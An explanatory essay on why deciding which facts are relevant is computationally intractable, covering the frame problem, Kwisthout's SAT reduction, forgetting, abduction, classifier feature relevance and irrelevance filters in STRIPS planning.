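# The computational difficulty of deciding what is relevant, and the shortcuts around it

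## What does it mean for a problem of relevance to be intractable?

For each decision, a reasoner who knows many things has to find the few that are relevant. Researchers in artificial intelligence, cognitive science and philosophy have studied this task under names such as relevance, abstraction and the frame problem. Computer scientists have proved that, if a widely held conjecture is true, several exact versions of the task are intractable, meaning that the work needed to guarantee the right answer on every input grows far faster than the input's size. Yet people and machines do pick out what matters, often in time to act, so they must be taking shortcuts. This raises the questions of what the shortcuts miss and whether faster machines could do without them.

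*Relevancy in Problem Solving* (Kwisthout, 2012) gives the example of a traveller who is standing in front of King's Cross station in London and wants to get to Trafalgar Square. A few facts bear on her plan, such as where the nearest underground station is and what time it is, since at 3 a.m. she will probably need a taxi. Endlessly many other facts don't. Some she can see, such as a yellow car going by and a businessman talking on his phone. Others she can't, such as that it is raining in Uganda, that somebody in Brooklyn has just emptied her glass, and that the radiation from the Pleiades is slightly above yesterday's level. Most of what she knows is irrelevant too, including her mother's birthday, the rules of chess and the boiling point of water. Her plan would be the same if any of these were different.

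### The change test

Suppose $n$ yes-or-no facts settle the answer to a yes-or-no question. Call any complete setting of the $n$ facts a situation. A fact is relevant to the question if there is at least one situation in which flipping that fact alone flips the answer. Kwisthout calls a fact that never makes such a difference "redundant". Logicians study much the same property as the independence of a formula from a variable. A main motive for studying it, according to *Propositional Independence* (2011), is the hope of speeding up inference by focusing on relevant knowledge.

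A factor is relevant if it would make a difference in at least one situation, even if it makes none in the current one. If the traveller takes the underground exactly when the trains are running and she can pay the fare, money is relevant to her decision even at 3 a.m., when no trains are running, because it would make a difference at noon. A factor can also appear in a rule without being relevant. Her rule could be rewritten so that she takes the underground if the trains are running, she has the fare and it is raining in Uganda, or if the trains are running, she has the fare and it is not raining in Uganda. The rain is still redundant, because she makes the same choice whether or not it falls. This is easy to see in a rule with two clauses but not in one with ten thousand, so a reasoner cannot simply read relevance off a description.

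The change test also depends on which situations are allowed. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes making himself a midnight snack and asks whether he would have acted as he did had he been told that the turkey was poisoned or the plate dirty. Those are sensible variations, but he also knows that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives and that opening the refrigerator does not set off a nuclear holocaust in the kitchen. These facts also pass the test if the allowed situations include ones where they are false. If strange enough situations are allowed, nearly everything becomes relevant to nearly everything. The formal results avoid this by fixing the facts and the rule in advance.

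### The frame problem, narrow and broad

Artificial intelligence researchers first encountered the difficulty in a more limited form, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. They wanted to describe actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. Object A is red and in the house. A program paints it blue, then moves it to the garden. It follows logically that A is in the garden, but not that A is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The designer has to add a statement that it doesn't (a "frame axiom"), and another that painting an object doesn't change its position. With M actions and N properties, the designer needs almost M times N frame axioms.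 A hundred actions and a thousand properties would require nearly 100,000 statements, each specifying that a particular action leaves a particular property unchanged.

*The Frame Problem Today* (1987), a workshop abstract, defines the frame problem as how to avoid listing everything an action does not change. The natural remedy is to assume by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express such a default, because a default conclusion must be withdrawn when an exception turns up, and in classical logic adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Logicians spent much of the 1980s and 1990s building systems that allow conclusions to be withdrawn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is more or less solved.

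This section concerns the broad version of the problem, which is how to find what matters without examining everything. Dennett illustrates it with three imaginary robots. Each has to fetch its spare battery, which sits on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had this fact in memory but failed to infer that the bomb would come out with the battery. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side-effects of its plans before acting. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their last model, R2D1, sorts implications by relevance and ignores the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, listing the thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant, when the bomb goes off. The sorting itself takes time, because R2D1 has to look at each implication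 in order to discard it. Dennett calls for a system that ignores most of what it knows without first going through it all.

The designers also can't decide once and for all what is relevant, because that depends on the task. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup is now ready to fill, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf under the cup is now bare. The philosopher Jerry Fodor based an argument against computational accounts of thinking on this open-endedness of relevance.

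The broad problem raises two worries. The philosophical worry is how a reasoner could ever establish that it had thought through everything important. The computational worry is how long the thinking would take, and the theorems address only this one. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* observes that the two coincide in a formalism where a program can always reach an answer eventually. The logic of yes-or-no facts is one such formalism. There, a program could check everything given enough time, and complexity theory studies how much time it would need.

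### Growth, and the classes of hard problems

In complexity theory, a "problem" is a general question with many instances. In an example from the computer scientist Bernhard Nebel (1994, *Artificial Intelligence*), solving crosswords is a problem and this morning's crossword is an instance. Complexity theorists study how the number of steps needed to solve an instance grows with its size $n$. Polynomial growth means that some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$, bounds the number of steps. Exponential growth means something like $2^n$, where each additional item doubles the work. At $n = 10$, $n^2$ is 100 and $2^n$ is 1,024. At $n = 50$, they are 2,500 and about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$.

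Nebel shows that faster hardware helps little when a method needs exponential time. On a machine a million times faster, a method that needs $n^2$ steps can handle instances a thousand times as large in the same time. A method that needs $2^n$ steps can handle instances with only 20 more items, so a planner that could cope with 50 facts can now cope with 70.

Researchers sort yes-or-no problems into classes by what it takes to answer them:

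- **P** contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time on every instance. Whether a town has a route from the station to the hotel shorter than two kilometres is in P.
- **NP** contains the problems for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however hard the proof may be to find. The philosopher Christopher Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, compares this to a jigsaw: assembling it may take days, while one look shows whether somebody has assembled it correctly. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. Given a formula built from yes-or-no variables with "and", "or" and "not", is there a setting of the variables that makes it true? Anyone who holds such a setting can demonstrate it in a single pass.
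- **coNP** is the mirror image, where a "no" has the easily checked proof. Is a given formula false under every setting? One setting that makes it true refutes the claim, but nobody knows a comparably short way to confirm it in general.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and it may take as long as it likes. A program that tries every setting of 50 variables can overwrite the same 50 cells each time, so it needs an enormous number of steps and almost no memory. SAT therefore belongs to PSPACE, and so does everything else in NP and coNP.

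Researchers compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a translation, computable in polynomial time, that turns every "yes" instance of A into a "yes" instance of B and every "no" into a "no". In Mole's example, A is the problem of deciding whether a traveller can visit every station of a subway network exactly once, and B is the problem of deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring territories match. Because A can be reduced to B, a fast method for map colouring would also give a fast method for subway tours, so map colouring is at least as hard. To show that a new problem is hard, one translates a known hard problem into the new one, though newcomers often get the direction backwards.

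A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP, as SAT does. The terms coNP-complete and PSPACE-complete are defined the same way for the classes coNP and PSPACE. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. Calling a problem intractable is therefore always conditional. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP. Most researchers expect PSPACE-complete problems to be even harder, but this is also unproven.

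### What a worst-case theorem claims

These results concern the worst case, meaning the hardest instances of each size. Mole explains that theorists don't judge a problem's difficulty by its easy instances, because a programmer can make any handful of instances easy, however hard the problem is, by working out the answers beforehand and storing them in a table.

If P differs from NP, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem, including any not yet discovered, can always give the right answer and always finish in polynomial time. The same limit applies to brains if we also assume the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, which holds that no physical system of human scale is exponentially faster than an ordinary computer. Mole regards this assumption as safe for cognitive science unless quantum effects turn out to matter in the brain.

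The theorem does not show how often hard instances occur. Certain questions about the best way to play a sequence of Tetris blocks are NP-hard, but the proof relies on sequences built to encode logic puzzles, so it does not show how well a person can do with the random blocks of a real game. Nebel reports a case where a small restriction removes the hardness altogether. Labelling the lines on a sketch map as rivers, roads and shores is NP-hard if a river may have its source on a street, but a computer can solve the problem efficiently once that is ruled out. Cognitive scientists study such restrictions systematically, looking for features of the input that stay small in practice.

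The theorem also allows for fast procedures that are sometimes wrong. Nebel quotes a textbook that defined artificial intelligence as solving exponentially hard problems in polynomial time, which is a contradiction. He resolves it by noting that the field usually accepts answers that are almost always almost correct, and so solves a weaker problem than the original. In his view, an NP-hardness proof justifies giving up the search for a method that is efficient, complete and accurate at once.

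Nebel and Mole disagree about how much to worry about the worst case. Nebel thinks that in most naturally occurring problems, hard cases come up often enough to matter. Mole thinks we rarely know whether they do. For relevance, Mole's caution seems the better starting point, because the answer depends on which questions planners actually face, and we can't learn that from a theorem about all possible inputs.

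### Beliefs, pairs and subsets

Informal arguments about relevance often slide between three different jobs. One is to go through the beliefs one at a time. Another is to go through them in pairs, which a planner might do because two facts can matter together when neither matters alone. If two underground lines lead to Trafalgar Square, closing either changes nothing while the other runs, and closing both puts the traveller in a taxi. The most ambitious job is to go through every possible subset of the beliefs, in case some larger combination matters. Counting each check as one step, the totals are:

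| Number of beliefs | One at a time ($n$) | Pairs (about $n^2/2$) | All subsets ($2^n$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1,225 | about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about $5 \times 10^{11}$ | a number with 301,030 digits |

A computer that makes a billion checks a second can check a million beliefs in a thousandth of a second and all their pairs in a little over eight minutes. Checking every subset would take thirteen days for just 50 beliefs and about 36 years for 60. For a million beliefs, the number of subsets alone makes the task infeasible, because no machine that anyone could build would get through a noticeable fraction of them.

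Polynomial does not mean quick, though. "We know trillions of things," Dennett writes, and at the same billion checks a second a single pass through one trillion beliefs takes about 17 minutes, which is a long time to wait for a sandwich. The pairs would take some sixteen million years. (His trillions include trivia such as a slice of bread being smaller than Mount Everest, which nobody stores as separate items.)

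A large number of subsets does not by itself make the problem intractable. The number of possible routes across a town can also grow exponentially, yet route-finding programs find the shortest one in polynomial time because they never list the routes. Suppose the planner wants the smallest set of facts that always suffices to fix the answer, a task Kwisthout calls abstraction. If every combination of facts is possible, that set consists of exactly the facts that pass the change test. The planner can therefore find it with $n$ tests, or 50 tests for 50 beliefs, without examining any subsets. The running time then depends on how many steps each test takes. In the table, each test takes one step, but a brute-force test has to check every situation that the other facts can form, and 49 yes-or-no facts form about 560 trillion.

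## How hard is it to tell whether a single fact matters?

Kwisthout proved that, unless P equals NP, no change test can be both exact and fast on every input, even if it avoids checking every situation.

### Kwisthout's framework

Kwisthout argues that complexity theorists usually start their analysis too late. When they ask how hard it is to find the shortest route to a hotel, they begin with a map of crossings and distances. Somebody has already decided that distances matter and the colour of the hotel's roof doesn't, and the analysis leaves out how hard that decision was.

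To include it, he describes the world as a space with an enormous number of dimensions, one for each property that things could have. Each point in the space is a complete state of the world. The traveller outside King's Cross starts at one point and solves her problem by moving through a sequence of others to any point in S, the region of states in which she is in Trafalgar Square. S contains many points, since she has arrived whether the bus going past is a number 5, an 11 or a 15.

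An objective function $o$ is 1 at every point in S and 0 everywhere else. Abstraction means finding the smallest set M of dimensions that determines $o$, so that $o(s) = o(s{\downarrow}M)$ for every point $s$, where $s{\downarrow}M$ is $s$ with all dimensions outside M deleted.

Kwisthout also says informally that the traveller's plan doesn't depend on anything outside M, but his formal definition covers only what counts as success. Whether the trains are running affects how she gets to Trafalgar Square, but not what counts as being there. Relevance to the plan is a separate problem, which planning researchers have studied.

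The proof needs only yes-or-no dimensions, so the difficulty doesn't come from fine detail, such as measuring distances in millimetres.

### The proof

With yes-or-no dimensions, a logical formula can serve as the objective function. The question is then whether a given variable in a given formula passes the change test. Anyone who could find M quickly could also answer this quickly, by looking to see whether the variable is in M. (Kwisthout requires M to have at least one member, so if nothing matters, M contains a single idle variable. Trying both of its values in any one situation shows that it is idle.)

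The proof is a reduction from SAT, the satisfiability problem:

1. Take any formula $F$.
2. Choose a new variable $x$ that does not occur in $F$, and form $G = F \land x$, which means "F and x".
3. Ask whether $x$ is relevant to $G$.

If $x$ is false, $G$ is false whatever the other variables are. If $x$ is true, $G$ has the same value as $F$. Flipping $x$ therefore changes $G$ exactly when the other variables make $F$ true. So $x$ is relevant to $G$ if $F$ can be satisfied and redundant otherwise, which means a fast test for relevance would also be a fast test for SAT.

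For example, suppose a ticket machine sells a special fare to customers who meet three conditions:

- the customer is a student or a pensioner
- the customer is not a student
- the customer is not a pensioner

These conditions are $F$. The machine also requires payment by card, which is $x$. Does it matter whether a customer pays by card?

| Student | Pensioner | All three conditions | Without the third condition |
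|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | fails the first | fails the first |
| no | yes | fails the third | satisfied |
| yes | no | fails the second | fails the second |
| yes | yes | fails the second and third | fails the second |

With all three conditions in force, nobody can buy the ticket, so the means of payment is irrelevant. If the railway drops the third condition, a pensioner who isn't a student can buy the ticket with a card but not with cash, so the means of payment becomes relevant even though the card rule hasn't changed. To find out whether the means of payment matters, one has to check whether the other conditions can all be met at once, which may be very hard with fifty facts and several hundred conditions.

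Deciding relevance is also no harder than SAT. To test a variable, a program can make one copy of the formula with the variable fixed as true and another with it fixed as false, then use a SAT solver to look for a situation where one copy is true and the other is false. One call to the solver is enough, although that call takes exponential time in the worst case.

### Proving that something does not matter

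To convince somebody that the means of payment matters under the relaxed rules, it is enough to describe two customers. Both are pensioners and neither is a student, but one pays by card and gets the ticket, while the other pays cash and doesn't. Anybody can check these two cases against the rules, even if there are thousands of rules. Such a pair is the short proof that puts relevance in NP. (Kwisthout's write-up asks only for two situations with different outcomes. They also have to be alike in everything except the fact being tested, or the difference in outcome might be due to something else.)

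Nobody knows a comparably short proof of irrelevance that works in every case. Some cases do have one. Under the original three conditions, one line is enough to show that the second and third exclude everyone the first admits. But deciding irrelevance is coNP-complete, so if every irrelevant fact had a short proof of its irrelevance, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. The lack of a known general proof is awkward for a reasoner who wants to save effort, because she needs to know which facts she can safely ignore.

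The difficulty depends on how the rules are written down. If they are given as a complete truth table, with one row for each situation and the outcome in the last column, a program can test whether a fact matters by comparing the outcomes of rows that differ only in that fact. This takes time roughly proportional to the length of the table, so it is easy by the standards of complexity theory. But the table for 50 facts is enormous, while a formula with the same content may fit on a page. Going through the whole table takes time exponential in the length of such a formula. No reasoner with many beliefs could store the table, so the theorem about compact descriptions applies to such reasoners.

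People ignore most things without proving them irrelevant. Kwisthout suggests that they go by "expected relevancy", a subjective rating from 0 to 1 of whether variation in some property is likely to affect the outcome. The rating depends on experience, heuristics and hints. A problem is easy to abstract if only a few properties rate highly, as when somebody is looking for a hotel, and hard if many do or if the person can't tell, as when somebody wants another person to love them. Kwisthout doesn't claim that people work out a rating for every property, which he says would be the frame problem "in disguise". He also leaves open how they arrive at the ratings, so expected relevancy describes which problems feel hard but not how people find the relevant facts.

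These ratings can be wrong. In one puzzle, Kwisthout asks for three connected straight lines that pass through nine dots arranged in a square. This is possible because dots on paper have some width, so the lines needn't go through their centres. Most people treat the dots as points and never consider their size. Expertise can make this worse, since mathematical training teaches people that points have no area. Kwisthout also retells the story of a chemical engineering student who tried to cover a chessboard with dominoes after two opposite corners had been removed. Each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so it can't be done. The student spent 18 hours on the puzzle and filled more than 60 pages with mathematics without considering the colours.

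### Checking what the rules mention

A program can use a cruder check that keeps every fact the formula mentions and drops the rest. This never discards a relevant fact, because a fact that the formula doesn't mention can't affect its value. Jérôme Lang, Paolo Liberatore and Pierre Marquis note in *Propositional Independence* that this "syntactical" check takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

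However, it keeps too much. It would keep the rain in Uganda in the traveller's rewritten rule, and the means of payment for the ticket that nobody can buy. It can also give different results for two formulas that mean the same thing, so what a program keeps depends partly on how somebody phrased its knowledge.

Checking that a list contains exactly the relevant facts combines the NP and coNP problems, because it requires proving that every fact on the list is relevant and that every other fact is irrelevant.

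Some restricted kinds of formula can be checked exactly and quickly. One kind consists of clauses with at most two parts, such as "student or pensioner". Another consists of Horn clauses, which are mostly rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does that one". In both cases, setting a variable to true or false leaves a formula of the same kind, so a program can compare the two versions quickly. The ticket machine's rules are of the first kind, so a computer could handle them quickly even if there were thousands.

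### Forgetting

A reasoner may also want to drop facts that do matter, because none of its questions will be about them. Logicians call this forgetting. To forget a variable $x$ in a formula $F$, one writes down $F$ with $x$ fixed as true, then $F$ with $x$ fixed as false, and joins the two with "or":

$$\text{Forget}(F, x) = F_{x=1} \lor F_{x=0}$$

Suppose the traveller takes the underground if the trains are running and a taxi if they aren't. If we forget whether the trains are running, we still know that she takes the underground or a taxi. This formula is weaker than the original, but it still implies everything the original implied about the underground and taxis alone.

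This kind of filter is attractive for a program that answers many questions about a few topics. But forgetting one variable can double the length of the formula, so forgetting twenty could make it about a million times as long. Simplification often helps, but Lang, Liberatore and Marquis show in *Propositional Independence* that the result can't always be expressed by a formula of polynomial length, unless an unlikely relationship between complexity classes holds. Giving the program unlimited time to search wouldn't help, because the obstacle is the length of the answer.

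Comparing two knowledge bases after forgetting is also hard. Suppose two engineers have described the same machine using different internal variables, and we want to know whether their descriptions agree about its visible behaviour. For every visible behaviour, we have to check whether each description allows it under some setting of its internal variables. This is a "for every ... there is ..." question, with one search inside another. The problem is complete for the class $\Pi_2^p$, one level above NP and coNP in the polynomial hierarchy. Theorists believe that such problems would remain hard even for a machine that could solve any SAT problem in a single step.

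### When a filter pays for itself

Filtering is pointless if finding the relevant facts takes longer than reasoning with all of them, which can easily happen. To remove redundant variables from a knowledge base, a program may have to solve a coNP-complete problem for each variable, even though answering a single query is itself only one coNP-complete problem. Lang, Liberatore and Marquis concede that this "may look paradoxical", but reply that the individual tests are often easy in practice and that the work can be worthwhile if the program will query the same knowledge base many times. For example, a filter that takes an hour to build and saves a minute per query recovers that hour after 60 queries.

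Filtering out irrelevant facts once and reusing the result works only if the questions have something in common. A travel information service can forget everything its customers never ask about and answer later queries from the smaller knowledge base. A person whose next problem might be about trains, dinner or her mother's birthday can't tell in advance what to forget, so she may have to redo much of the filtering each time.

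### Relevance to an explanation

Diagnosis looks like a promising case for reuse, because a mechanic's knowledge of cars stays the same while the symptoms vary. Reasoning from symptoms to possible causes is called abduction. An abduction problem has a theory, a set of possible causes called hypotheses, and some observations. An explanation is a set of these hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, implies the observations.

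Liberatore and Schaerf's *Compilability of Abduction* gives the example of a writer whose TeX document won't compile after a co-author sends some macros. The writer might have used a macro with the wrong arguments, or might have the wrong version of TeX. The macros might also need a certain package, or be incompatible with it, but not both. Any of these four faults would explain the error. If combinations count too, there are eleven explanations, because four of the fifteen non-empty sets of faults contain the contradictory pair.

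In this field, a hypothesis is "relevant" if it belongs to at least one explanation, which is different from passing the change test and harder to establish. The observations must follow in every situation that fits an explanation, so even checking a proposed explanation can be intractable. According to *Complexity of Propositional Abduction for Restricted Sets of Boolean Functions*, Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved in 1995 that deciding whether any explanation exists is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. This class is the mirror image of $\Pi_2^p$, with questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every situation, ...?"

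If every explanation counts, however long, deciding whether a hypothesis is relevant is just as hard as deciding whether an explanation exists. A new hypothesis that the theory never mentions can be added to any explanation without invalidating it, so it is relevant exactly when an explanation exists. This definition can count a hypothesis as relevant even if it contributes nothing to the explanation. Researchers therefore often accept only minimal explanations, which contain no unnecessary hypotheses.

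Liberatore and Schaerf proved that deciding relevance keeps its full $\Sigma_2^p$ difficulty even if a program can process the theory and the hypotheses before it sees the symptoms, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which theorists consider unlikely. They allowed the program unlimited time for this step but required the result it stores to have polynomial length. Without this limit, it could store the answer for every possible set of symptoms.

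The proof relies on a universal theory, which contains every possible three-part clause over a given vocabulary, each with a switch that turns it on. The observations specify which switches are on. All abduction problems of a given size then share the same theory and differ only in their observations, so preparation done before the observations arrive cannot make use of those differences. Theories of real cars are not like this, and preparation may well help with the faults that mechanics usually see. The theorem only rules out a method of preparation that would work for every theory.

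### Which features matter to a classifier?

Researchers ask similar questions about classifiers (programs that sort inputs into classes) to explain individual predictions. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) gives the example of a film recommender that uses a film's length, rating, year and whether it is historical. It recommends a 90-minute film from 2005 with a rating of 0.85. The film's length and rating guarantee this result whatever its other features are, and so do its length and year. Each pair is a "sufficient reason", a set of features that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if any feature were removed.

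The length is in both sufficient reasons, so it is necessary for this prediction. The rating and the year are each in only one, so they are relevant but not necessary. A feature is "useful" if it makes a difference to the prediction for at least one possible film, which is the same as the change test.

Necessity is easy to check. A feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the prediction for the current input, so a program can try the feature's other values. If there are only a few values, this is fast for any classifier that runs quickly, including a neural network. The hard part of the change test is therefore searching all the other situations, and a reasoner who cares only about the current one can skip that search and test each fact directly.

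But this quick check can miss features that matter. Changing the film's rating alone makes no difference, because the length and year still guarantee the recommendation, and changing the year alone makes no difference either. A program that discarded every feature that failed the check would discard both, although they can matter together, as the traveller's two underground lines did.

The other two properties depend on the kind of classifier. A decision tree asks a series of questions about the input, and each answer leads to a separate branch. In a free binary decision diagram, branches can merge again, although no path asks about the same feature twice. An ordered diagram also has to ask its questions in the same order on every path. As of July 2025, Capdevielle and Cifuentes gave the following picture:

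| Classifier | Does changing the feature alter this prediction? (necessary) | Is it in some sufficient reason for this prediction? (relevant) | Does it ever make a difference? (useful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | fast | fast | fast |
| Ordered diagram | fast | open | fast |
| Free diagram | fast | NP-complete | open |

The last column depends on how hard it is to tell whether two classifiers always agree. A yes-or-no feature is useless exactly when the classifier with that feature fixed as "yes" always agrees with the classifier with it fixed as "no". Conversely, given any two classifiers, one can build a third that uses the first if a new feature is present and the second if it is absent, and the new feature is useless exactly when the original two always agree.

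For classifiers written as a list of alternative conditions joined by "or", comparing two such classifiers is intractable, and so is testing whether a feature is useful. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call the usefulness problem coNP-complete, but that label fits the question of whether a feature is useless, because one input and one changed value are a short proof that a feature is useful.

Even for decision trees, checking a group of features is harder than checking one. A program can quickly check whether some sufficient reason contains a particular pair, but the exponent in the running time goes up by one with each feature added to the group. For groups of unlimited size, the problem is NP-complete.

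Finding the smallest sufficient reason is also hard, and this may be closer to what a reasoner wants. At 3 a.m., the traveller only needs to know that no trains are running to conclude that she should take a taxi. If a program can quickly check whether a set of facts is sufficient, it can easily find a sufficient set from which nothing can be removed. It starts with all the facts and tests them one at a time, dropping each one if the rest still guarantee the answer. But the result depends on the order in which it tests them, and a much smaller set may exist.

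Capdevielle and Cifuentes show how to build a decision tree whose sufficient reasons correspond to the solutions of a hitting-set problem. For example, the problem might be to choose a group of people that includes at least one member of every committee, with nobody in the group unnecessary. Finding the smallest such group is NP-hard, so finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard too, even for a decision tree, where testing any single feature is fast.

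## How hard is it for a planner to tell what it can ignore?

Kwisthout's definition of relevance covers what counts as reaching a goal, but not the facts that affect how to reach it, such as whether the traveller outside King's Cross has a travel card. A planner that could find such facts and ignore everything else would have much less to search through. Researchers have built many filters to do this, but they have also proved that a perfect filter would be as hard to run as the planner itself.

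### Facts, actions and a goal

Most of this work uses a format called STRIPS, named after a 1971 planning program. A STRIPS task has a list of facts that can be true or false, a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. By convention, any fact not listed in an action's effects stays the same, which is how the format deals with the narrow frame problem.

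Suppose the traveller starts at King's Cross in the daytime, with a travel card but no cash, and wants to be at Trafalgar Square. Her options are:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the underground | at King's Cross, has card | at Trafalgar Square | at King's Cross |
| Take the night bus | at King's Cross, has card, evening | at Trafalgar Square | at King's Cross |
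| Take the train to Edinburgh | at King's Cross | at Edinburgh | at King's Cross |
| Wait until evening | none | evening | none |
| Buy a travel card | has cash | has card | has cash |
| Withdraw cash | none | has cash | none |
| Take a photograph | none | has photograph | none |

The shortest plan is a single ride on the underground. She could also wait until evening and take the night bus.

Real tasks are much larger, because designers write actions as templates and a program then fills in every combination of objects, a step called grounding. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, counts the facts and moves for a robot stacking toy blocks on a table. With $b$ blocks, there are $b^2 + b$ facts about what is on what and $b^3 - b^2$ possible moves. For 100 blocks, that is 10,100 facts and 990,000 moves, even if the goal involves only two of the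 blocks.

### Why planning is PSPACE-complete

Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete, so planning is probably harder than SAT. A satisfying assignment is a short proof that a formula can be satisfied, but a plan can be far longer than the description of the task it solves. *On Reachability, Relevance, and Resolution in the Planning as Satisfiability Approach* (Brafman, 2001) describes a binary counter with four bits and four actions. Each action can be used only when its bit is off and all the lower bits are on, and it turns its bit on and the lower bits off. Getting from 0000 to 1111 takes 15 steps. A counter with 50 bits has only 50 actions, but its plan has about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ steps.

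A program can still answer the question with little memory. To find out whether one state can lead to another within $N$ steps, it tries each possible halfway state and checks both halves the same way, allowing $N/2$ steps for each. With $n$ facts, the shortest plan has fewer than $2^n$ steps, since a longer one would repeat a state and the steps between the repeats could be removed. The halving goes about $n$ levels deep, and the program stores only a few states per level, so the problem is in PSPACE.

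For the other half of the proof, Bylander turns any program that uses a polynomial amount of memory into a planning task. The facts record what is in each memory cell and which instruction comes next, the actions carry out the instructions, and the goal is for the program to answer "yes". A fast method for planning could therefore be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

The problem stays PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. It becomes NP-complete if actions can only make facts true, and solvable in polynomial time if, in addition, no precondition requires a fact to be false. Many filters reduce the problem to this last case by ignoring any effect that makes a fact false.

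Bylander called his results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", but noted that they concern the worst case. In other work, he had found that most tasks could be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about how the tasks are distributed.

### Irrelevance is as hard as planning

Nebel, Dimopoulos and Koehler, in *Ignoring Irrelevant Facts and Operators in Plan Generation* (1997), distinguish several degrees of irrelevance. A fact or action is completely irrelevant if it is part of no plan. The train to Edinburgh is an example, because the traveller has no way of getting back. It is "solution irrelevant" if it may be part of some plans but a planner can solve the problem without it, as with the night bus. They proved that deciding either property is PSPACE-complete, as planning itself is.

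One direction of the proof shows that a planner is enough to decide irrelevance. The night bus is solution irrelevant if the planner gives the same answer for the task with the bus and the task without it. To test whether an action is completely irrelevant, we can change the task so that every plan has to use it, for example by giving the action a new effect and adding that effect to the goal. If the changed task has no plan, the action is completely irrelevant.

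The other direction shows that a test for irrelevance is enough to decide whether a plan exists:

1. Take any planning task.
2. Add a new fact, "finished", to its goal.
3. Add a new action, "finish", with no preconditions, as the only way to make that fact true.
4. Ask whether "finish" is solution irrelevant.

If the original task has a plan, the new one does too, but only as long as "finish" is available, so "finish" is relevant. If the original task has no plan, adding or removing "finish" changes nothing, so it is irrelevant. This is similar to the ticket machine, where the means of payment mattered exactly when a customer could meet the other conditions.

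Solution irrelevance is a change test that asks whether a plan exists, limited to the present task. The test is slow because each answer requires solving a planning problem, whereas the film recommender's test of the present case was fast because its classifier was fast.

As with the film's rating and year, it isn't safe to discard everything that fails when tested separately. The underground is also solution irrelevant, because the traveller could wait for the night bus, so a filter has to discard one ride and then test again.

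In *Safe, Strong and Tractable Relevance Analysis for Planning* (2013), Haslum, Helmert and Jonsson say that an ideal filter would be safe (it never removes the last plan or the optimal one), strong (it finds most of what is irrelevant) and efficient. They call these aims contradictory, and existing filters differ mainly in which aims they sacrifice.

### A strong, fast and unsafe filter

Nebel and colleagues gave up the guarantee that their method would keep everything a plan needs. They wanted to help Graphplan, the fastest planner of the time. Graphplan works forward from the starting state and considers every action that might be possible, so irrelevant information can slow it down. In one test, the robot could paint blocks in up to 30 colours, but all the blocks started white and had to end white. Painting was unnecessary, yet Graphplan's running time rose with the number of colours.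 Its own filter couldn't help because the goal mentioned colour.

Their heuristic looks for a small set of starting facts from which the goal seems reachable:

1. Begin with the facts in the goal. For each one, list the actions that would make it true, then do the same for the preconditions of those actions, and continue until the chains end in facts that are true at the start.
2. Ignore all conflicts, including the possibility that one action undoes what another needs.
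3. For each fact along the way, record which sets of starting facts would be enough to produce it, and keep only the ten smallest sets.
4. Choose the smallest set that produces the whole goal, and discard the other starting facts.

For example, suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are true at the start, and the goal is $x$ and $y$. One action produces $x$ from $a$ and $b$, another produces $x$ from $b$ and $c$, and a third produces $y$ from $c$. The goal can be reached from all three starting facts or from just $b$ and $c$, so the heuristic discards $a$. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, for the same reason as the committee problem in the previous section, so the program keeps only ten candidates at each point.

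The program can apply the result more or less strictly. The strictest version keeps only the grounded actions that the chosen facts support. A looser one keeps the chosen facts and every action, and the loosest keeps every fact about any object that the chosen facts mention. These are some of the times, in seconds, with a single smallest set:

| Task | Graphplan alone | Filtering actions | Filtering starting facts |
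|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, large | 319 | 26 | 44 |
| Rocket, a | 107 | no plan found | 0.4 |
| Rocket, b | 498 | no plan found | 17 |
| Logistics, a | 1,954 | 928 | 3,355 |

The largest gain came on a task in a simulated Manhattan, which the planning researcher Drew McDermott had devised. Graphplan alone ran for 24 CPU hours, then exhausted the machine's gigabyte of memory without finding a plan. The loosest version of the filter took 14 seconds, and Graphplan then found a 40-step plan in another 12. McDermott had believed that 43 steps was the minimum. His own planner, the best rival, averaged 16 minutes on a computer about 15 times slower, so the filter's advantage over it was smaller than its advantage over Graphplan alone.

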